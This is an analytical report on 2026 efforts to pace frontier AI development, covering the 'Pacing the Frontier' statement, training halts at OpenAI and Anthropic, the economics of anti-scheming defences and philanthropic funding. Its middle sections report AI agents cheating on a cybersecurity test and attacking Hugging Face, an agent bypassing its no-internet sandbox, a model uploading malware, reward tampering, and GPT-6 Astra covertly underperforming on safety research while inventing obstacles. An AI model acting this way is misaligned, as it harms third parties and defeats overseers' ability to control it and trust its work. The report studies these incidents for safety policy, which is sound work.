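"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to use them. It came out eight days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories write that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed". They say AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need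 the option to buy time", they write, but competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

They preferred the word "pace" to "pause". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes a comparison by the AI safety writer Daniel Eth in *The Pacing of the Frontier*: pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

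On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,300 within a week. By one rough count, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Many were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

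Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The signatories' reasons varied. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another colleague, Geoff Penington, expected difficulties with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

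The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories who were wary of what they were asking for. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new instruments would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

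The statement is a clear case of securing an option, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to prepare for it. But their agreement is weak evidence of whether they would support a slowdown when the time came, and the option's value depends on that support.

### Too little, or too much

Nate Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but said it played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

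Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought many fewer people would have signed the statement if it had said "stop". He was probably right, given how cautious some signatories were. Soares's point about security is harder to answer. If safeguards can't contain a self-improving AI, a slowdown that gives companies a few more months to strengthen them removes little of the risk, and only a long halt would be enough.

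The policy researcher Tim Fist made the more practical complaint that the statement did not describe the measures its authors had in mind or offer evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers.

Other critics thought the signatories were asking for too much, or for the wrong reasons. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Critics also asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

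If one company stops developing AI on its own, it gives up its position and its rivals carry on. The worry about regulatory capture has some basis. A rule that companies must devote 70 percent of their computing power to customers would be easy for OpenAI to follow and very hard for a new company with no customers yet. Regulators could exempt small developers, but then they would have to decide when a developer stops being small.

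On China, the AI Futures Project replies that American companies are not secure enough to keep a determined government from stealing their models. If they raced to build a more powerful AI, China could therefore steal it soon after they finished. This is a good argument for improving security first, but it doesn't show that China would slow down too.

### What followed

Politicians responded quickly, but mostly with statements. On 4 August, in *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026) became one of the first members of Congress to support the signatories and called for mandatory rules on AI. A month later, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest frontier AI safety laws asked all frontier developers to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent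 a catastrophe.

Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui expected agreement to be hard to reach. The same month, Amodei published an essay proposing that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

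Later in September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline might give each side earlier warning, but neither could use it to verify that anyone has slowed down. Trump told reporters soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

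Little money followed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic pledged a specific sum with its endorsement, and the AI Futures Project still described verification tools as something the government or companies could fund. The $4.1 million in grants for flexible chip mechanisms came two years before the statement, and it is a very small amount for a capacity that its supporters consider urgent.

Anthropic has made progress in one area, as independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay also proposes federal legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators at every frontier company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier. Under this proposal, the government could block training as well as releases.

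### What OpenAI's halts cost

OpenAI has stopped frontier training twice since July 2026, which gives some idea of what a developer gives up by slowing down. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It then restarted some work under tighter security but kept its largest planned run on hold.

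On 20 September, despite the new security, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. Five days later, OpenAI announced a second halt to training. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further by attacking it.

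OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had cut its training environments off from the internet and, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. Together the two halts lasted about six weeks.

OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) cites figures from investors that allow a rough upper estimate. In the quarter to June, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so it spent about $19 billion, or almost $1.5 billion a week. If the halts had wasted all of that spending for six weeks, they would have cost $8.8 billion. The real loss was surely much smaller, because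 OpenAI kept serving customers and running smaller experiments. Altman also said that the first halt would affect later releases, not the next ones.

Some of the burden continues after training restarts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is partly offset because the monitoring catches dangerous behaviour even if no one orders a wider slowdown.

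A slowdown across the industry would cost far more. If three companies of OpenAI's size each wasted a fifth of their spending for a year, the total would be about $46 billion, more than twice the $20 billion in the invented example, without counting the delayed benefits of AI. But none of the three would fall behind the others, which is much of what a company fears when it stops alone.

The halts also exposed weaknesses in the trigger and the restart rule. Wu (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that in the September incident an alarm went off within 15 minutes and staff began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but they took 2.5 hours to end the run. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, and its first decision proved premature. Liu describes online critics who asked what evidence outsiders would see and suspected that a company could cite safety as the reason for halting a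 run that had simply gone badly.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has slowed development without an accident prompting it. On 30 November, its CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives the dates as November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei added that the company would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

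He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei is concerned with Anthropic's position. If its lead over a rival is three months, a model that arrives six weeks late uses up almost half of it. Lifland is asking when anyone will have dangerous AI, and the delay affects that date much less because rivals keep going at full speed and Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose that every six months, better methods double what a given amount of computing power can achieve. A training run that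 starts six weeks late then gets about 17 percent more out of the same computers, which makes up for part of the lost time.

A company can therefore sacrifice a lot for a slowdown that barely delays the danger. But delay was not Anthropic's main aim. If the six weeks prevent the theft of the model or improve its behavior, they could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

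Restricting what companies do with a finished model can buy more time. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
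|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits add up because each model is used to build the next, whereas postponing a single training run causes only one delay. The estimates are uncertain, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. If only one company followed the 14-day rule, the effect on the frontier would be much smaller than that of a law that covered everyone.

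Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time is necessary. Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland expects reducing the risks that far to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a long slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

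If Amodei is right, the most useful parts of pause capacity are domestic, and companies and Congress could build most of them within a few years. Lifland's view implies that those parts only provide time to negotiate, and that most of the value comes from equipment China would trust.

### Would leaders use the brake too often, or never?

The halts of 2026 offer only limited reassurance to people who fear that a government would slow AI needlessly. OpenAI restarted within weeks both times, but a company, unlike a government, loses money every day it waits. A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers this a bigger danger with risk limits, which depend on the assessors' judgement, than with fixed shares of computing power, which apply equally to every frontier company and are easy to check.

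So far there is more evidence for the opposite fear, that a slowdown will come too late. Since July, AI agents have broken into outside companies and government websites, more than 1,300 AI employees have asked for a way to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. But the president has ruled out a slowdown, and the companies have acted separately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Waiting for an agreed milestone also risks acting too late, because by the time everyone accepts that AI has passed it, AI may have passed a more dangerous one too.

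A milder slowdown would help with both problems, because leaders would be more willing to order it and a mistake would cost less. In the invented example, a severe slowdown costs $20 billion and averts $60 billion of the loss. Suppose a mild one costs $2 billion and averts $20 billion, and that when a slowdown is needed, leaders would order the mild one 80 percent of the time and the severe one 50 percent of the time. If they never ordered either needlessly, the severe slowdown would be worth more on average, at $1 billion against $0.72 billion before the cost of preparation. If they ordered either one needlessly 2 percent of the time, the mild one would be worth slightly more, at $0.68 billion against $0.62 billion.

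The AI Futures Project recommends starting now with a mild step, a trial in which companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to published safety research. The trial would produce useful research even if nobody ordered a slowdown, and regulators would learn how to check the companies' figures. Without that practice, governments that had to stop AI development together at short notice might have no way to do it except switching off most of the chips, the option they would be least willing to order.

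## Defences against scheming and how AI companies pay for them

An AI company can build defences against scheming by itself, with its own staff and computers, whereas a slowdown works only if several companies or governments act together. The world's protection from scheming therefore depends largely on which defences a few companies think are worth paying for.

The defences serve four purposes:

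| Purpose | Example | Value if no model ever schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden aims | Tests that give a model a chance to deceive | Finds some ordinary faults before release |
| Training against deception | Rewarding a model for admitting it could not finish a task | Fewer false reports to customers |
| Monitoring | A second model that checks what the first is doing and alerts staff | Catches careless or mistaken actions |
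| Making wrong aims less dangerous | Training a model to prefer a safe, modest reward to a gamble | Very little |

The last of the four purposes is the least familiar. Suppose a model has an aim of its own and a 1 percent chance of seizing $1 billion to pursue it. If the model values every dollar equally, its developer would have to offer it more than $10 million to cooperate instead. If extra money quickly loses its value to the model, as it does for most people, a few thousand dollars might be enough. Nobody knows yet whether training can reliably make very capable models value money this way. A model with the right aims doesn't need this training, so this purpose is the closest of the four to pure contingent work.

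These defences cost money even if no model ever schemes, and after a year without alarms an executive can't easily tell whether no scheming occurred or the defences missed it. Good test results are also hard to interpret. Transformer reported that Apollo Research found its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, less informative because the model often recognised them as tests.

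### What the evidence of 2026 shows

In September 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that models in public use could suddenly begin harmful scheming. Three findings from 2026 are relevant to how likely such scheming is now.

| Finding | Did the models hide what they were doing? | Did they have an aim beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face (July) | They used forbidden channels, mainly to help one another | Some worked for the group instead of on their own tasks |
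| Claude models broke into real systems (assessed in September) | Anthropic found no attempt to | Anthropic found none |
| GPT-6 Astra did weaker safety research (November) | Yes | Unknown |

The attack on Hugging Face began mainly as cheating on a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not raise their scores. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in to investigate, described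 this as score-seeking and not a longer-term scheme.

More worryingly, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. A model with a hidden aim might do the same, since access is useful for almost any purpose. But other agents refused to take part, and OpenAI did not report any aim that outlasted the test.

Anthropic's four incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When researchers reran parts of the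 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless determination to finish the task.

Neither fault is scheming, since the models kept to the exercise and Anthropic found no sign that they tried to escape oversight. Still, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of its internal workings also gave weak evidence that it sometimes expressed more confidence than it had. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate, which matters because some monitoring relies on such accounts.

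In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate may be a poor guide to how they would behave on real systems.

The November finding comes closest to scheming. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matching tasks framed as research to make models more capable. The model did not disclose that its work was worse. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

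The model tended to do weaker work on tasks about which it expressed ethical doubts. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. A model that quietly does a bad job of something it objects to is deceiving its developer, but it is not necessarily seeking power or following a plan that extends beyond the task. OpenAI has not found the exact cause of the weaker work.

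The finding also means that a company can get less safety research from its models. At these rates, the company would need 60 percent more attempts to complete the same number of items (16 ÷ 10). So the evidence that makes scheming seem more likely also makes one of the main ways of preparing for it less effective.

How much the 2026 findings should change the probability of harmful scheming depends on how surprising they would be if no model were ever going to scheme. Suppose someone in 2025 gave a 5 percent chance that a frontier model would eventually scheme and cause serious harm. If the findings are three times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the estimate should rise to about 14 percent. If they are ten times as likely, it should rise to about 34 percent. Ten seems too high, because models that never scheme could also cheat on tests and misread evidence.

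The case for monitoring became stronger even for people who think scheming will never happen. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its own incidents. In the earlier formula, the events of 2026 raised b, the everyday benefit of monitoring, more clearly than p.

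### Why a company may spend too little

Before the July attack, OpenAI already used monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on the cybersecurity tests. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The cheapest improvement would have been to use an existing defence more widely and act on its alarms.

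The amount of safety spending that is best for a company may be well short of what would be best for everyone. Let h be the share of the loss from a disaster that would fall on the company. Let g be what the company gains from the work in other ways, such as fewer accidents, a better reputation, and more recruits and customers. Then

**the company gains if p × e × h × L + g > c**

**society gains if p × e × L + b > c**

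The company spends too little when the second condition holds and the first does not. The $400 million programme from earlier has an expected benefit to society of $1 billion. If the company would bear 10 percent of the loss, its own expected benefit is $100 million, so g must be $300 million for the company to break even.

For the worst disasters, h is tiny. Anthropic is a $1 trillion public company, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). At $10 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion. If Anthropic's shareholders also lost everything, their financial loss would be about 0.03 percent of that.

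A company bears a larger share of the damage from disasters it could survive. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Without insurance, a company has to pay for more of the damage itself, so it has a stronger reason to prevent the disaster. That reason weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay before going bankrupt.

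A company can also choose to care about losses that fall on others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. If w is the weight the company gives to other people's losses, its condition becomes

**p × e × [h + w × (1 − h)] × L + g > c**

The table shows the programme's net value to a company that would bear 10 percent of the loss.

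| Other gains to the company (g) | Other people's losses count for nothing (w = 0) | They count for 30 percent (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$300 million | −$30 million |
| $150 million | −$150 million | +$120 million |
| $350 million | +$50 million | +$320 million |

A duty to balance interests doesn't determine the value of w, so two boards could follow the duty in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same programme.

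### Accidents, recruits and customers

Avoiding accidents may be the largest part of g. OpenAI's two training halts cost at most roughly $8.8 billion. If they cost even one-twentieth of that, preventing similar halts would be worth $440 million, enough to pay for the hypothetical programme.

Amodei argues that recruiting gives AI companies another strong incentive to act responsibly. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, he says, and he calls this process a "race to the top".

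This account of how good practices spread is plausible, but it works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but few outsiders can judge whether its monitors cover every internal experiment. The advantage also shrinks as rivals copy a practice, although society gains from the copying. A company that cares only about its competitive position would therefore prefer safety work that is easy to advertise and hard to imitate.

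AI companies can advertise some safety results, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in public products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers who want to give an AI agent access to their computers have good reason to care about that result. It is much less informative about whether the model has a hidden aim, or about the weaker safety research that OpenAI disclosed two months later.

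Safety commitments can also drive customers away. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reported that the prospectus warns the continuing dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute is about how people use the models, not scheming, but it shows that g can be negative.

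### What the companies have spent

The public record contains many examples of safety work but few budgets. AI Frontiers reports spending of hundreds of millions of dollars a year by leading developers, but that covers much more than work on scheming.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains some of the most useful detail. In February, the company threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier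 work.

If each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year and spent three months on the work, their time would have cost roughly $37.5 million. That is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $16.8 billion. Postponing the products may have cost more than the engineers' time. Much of the work would also protect Anthropic from human hackers, so it would have been worth doing even with no risk of scheming.

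Some evidence suggests that fixing the training tasks helped. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the public models they tested misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports a positive e for preventing reckless cheating, but not necessarily for preventing a hidden long-term aim.

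After the July incidents, both companies spent more. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring. Neither company gave a dollar figure for this work in its August account, and OpenAI did not say how many people it had moved.

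In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. In response to Leike's criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it.

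Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount set aside would have become a smaller share of its computing power over time, because the promise applied only to computing power the company had already secured. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of its 2023 total is 2.5 percent of its 2026 total. A pledge meant to keep pace with more capable models would have to be a share of current computing power, with regular public reports.

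No frontier company appears to publish how much it devotes to defences against scheming. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he didn't say how much. A headcount would help only if the company explained what the people did. For example, Anthropic's alignment team tests models for unexpected behaviour but also develops its chatbot's personality, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*.

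The companies could afford much more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One percent of those commitments would be about $8 billion, almost 80 times what the world spent on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

### What the White House Accord requires

Some new spending may result from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

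The companies therefore have to set up the teams and choose the auditors before they know what standards they must meet. A company that already has a safety team may not need to spend anything extra on one. The auditors are more likely to add something, because they could check whether monitors cover the experiments a company says they cover. But a company that pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could drop the work if it became expensive.

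### Critics and the companies' replies

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to find one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer.

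More money would not fully answer these criticisms. Coxon objects to the race itself, and Hubinger doubts that the research will succeed in time. If they are right, e is low at the current pace, and a larger safety budget would achieve little unless companies also slowed down. Lifland doubts that safety research could be completed in a year or two, even if AI sped it up.

Amodei, who is more optimistic about what careful companies can achieve, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says it would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make it sound as normal as possible to investors.

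Outsiders have little way to check whether an AI company is giving anything up for safety. When Anthropic announced its training delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. Such transfers are better evidence than a delay, because the company gives up the work those researchers would otherwise have done. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic reported how many researchers moved and for how long.

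Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, welcomed the training halts but told Nolan that companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls". OpenAI and Anthropic did add monitors over the summer that can block a dangerous action or alert staff to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is an improvement on June, when staff saw a warning and let the test continue, but it depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and they mostly failed to detect GPT-6 Astra's weaker safety research.

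Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, but this doesn't answer his complaint about audits. The auditors the companies have now promised to hire could help if they were free to publish what they found, including how much staff time and computing power went to safety.

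## How philanthropies decide and what they have paid for

An AI company has a financial reason to pay for safety work only when its own gains cover the cost. A foundation can give full weight to other people's losses, and it can risk being wrong. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* argues that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses have to satisfy shareholders, while a philanthropy can back unproven ideas for decades. If $100 million of treaty equipment went unused, a ministry that had bought it might face an inquiry, while a foundation would at worst have an unhappy donor.

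Foundations seem well placed to fund tools that may never be needed, but little of their money goes to such tools, partly because of how they look for success.

### Betting on a few successes

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. Coefficient Giving considers a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths no better than one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. Its examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and the heiress Katharine McCormick's support for research that led to the contraceptive pill. It conceded that looking only at famous successes could hide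 how many similar projects had failed. In the current version of the policy, it adds that staff suspect their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

Suppose a foundation makes 20 independent grants of $5 million, each with a 10 percent chance of success. It should expect two successes, and the $100 million is well spent if each is worth more than $50 million. The chance that all 20 grants fail is 12 percent, so the foundation will probably have at least one success to learn from.

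Now suppose all 20 grants pay for tools that are useful only under an AI treaty, and the treaty has a 5 percent chance of happening. Each grant's chance of producing a hit falls to 0.5 percent, so a hit has to be worth $1 billion. A tool that helps prevent a catastrophe could easily be worth that much. But the foundation has about a 96 percent chance of getting no hits, in which case nobody can tell from the results whether it chose its grants well.

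Some of Coefficient Giving's rules for finding hits also work badly for contingent projects. It looks for people with strong track records, but nobody has a record of verifying AI treaties. It declines projects if staff aren't sure what success would look like. A contingent project can pass that test by setting an intermediate goal, such as a chip that hired attackers fail to break. Reaching the goal would show that the tool works, but not that anyone will need or use it.

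Funders often judge success instead by whether a grantee grows. Manifund, a platform that lets individuals give out other people's money, made an early grant of $143,000 to the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its grants of this kind. This is useful evidence that Manifund spotted a team that a larger funder came to admire, but it doesn't measure any reduction in risk. Judging grants by growth would also count a good treaty tool as a failure if it attracted no second donor.

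### Two ways to choose grants

At Coefficient Giving, individual staff members have much of the say. A grant typically goes through these steps:

1. A grantmaker finds a project. It may come from an applicant or an existing grantee, or the grantmaker may identify a gap and recruit someone to fill it.
2. The grantmaker looks at how important the problem is, how much others already spend on it, and whether this team could make progress.
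3. The grantmaker writes up the case, considers the best and worst plausible outcomes, and forecasts the odds of success.
4. The grantmaker compares the expected return with the foundation's bar, the minimum that justifies a grant.
5. Usually only one other person has to actively sign off.
6. Staff later check the forecasts against what happened.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a training placement with Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, mentions interviewing outside experts and pitching neglected work to potential grantees. The process can be quick. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

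The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a group of outside evaluators, called recommenders, and a computer program. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve who took part in 2025. The process works roughly like this:

1. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollars to each applicant would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more.
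2. The program lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives some money to whichever applicant that recommender values most at that point.
3. The recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss, argue about them, and revise their figures.
4. The donor states how much he values deferring to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

Letting recommenders take turns can produce a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose recommenders A and B each have $100,000 to allocate. A gives a treaty tool a score of 9, and gives a testing project 5 for its first $100,000 and 4 for its second. B gives the treaty tool 0, and gives the testing project 8 for its first $100,000 and 6 for its second. If they take turns, each project gets $100,000. If they average their scores, the testing project gets all $200,000, because its second $100,000 averages 5 and the treaty tool averages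 4.5.

The fund uses both methods, since it adds an artificial recommender whose figures are the average of all the others. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, was to receive $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from one of the three panels and nothing from the artificial average. Letting one panel provide most of a grant suits contingent work, because people disagree widely about the probability of a treaty, and a project may deserve money even if most evaluators think its scenario is too unlikely.

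### What the main funders have committed

The largest funders define their totals differently:

| Funder | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Same |
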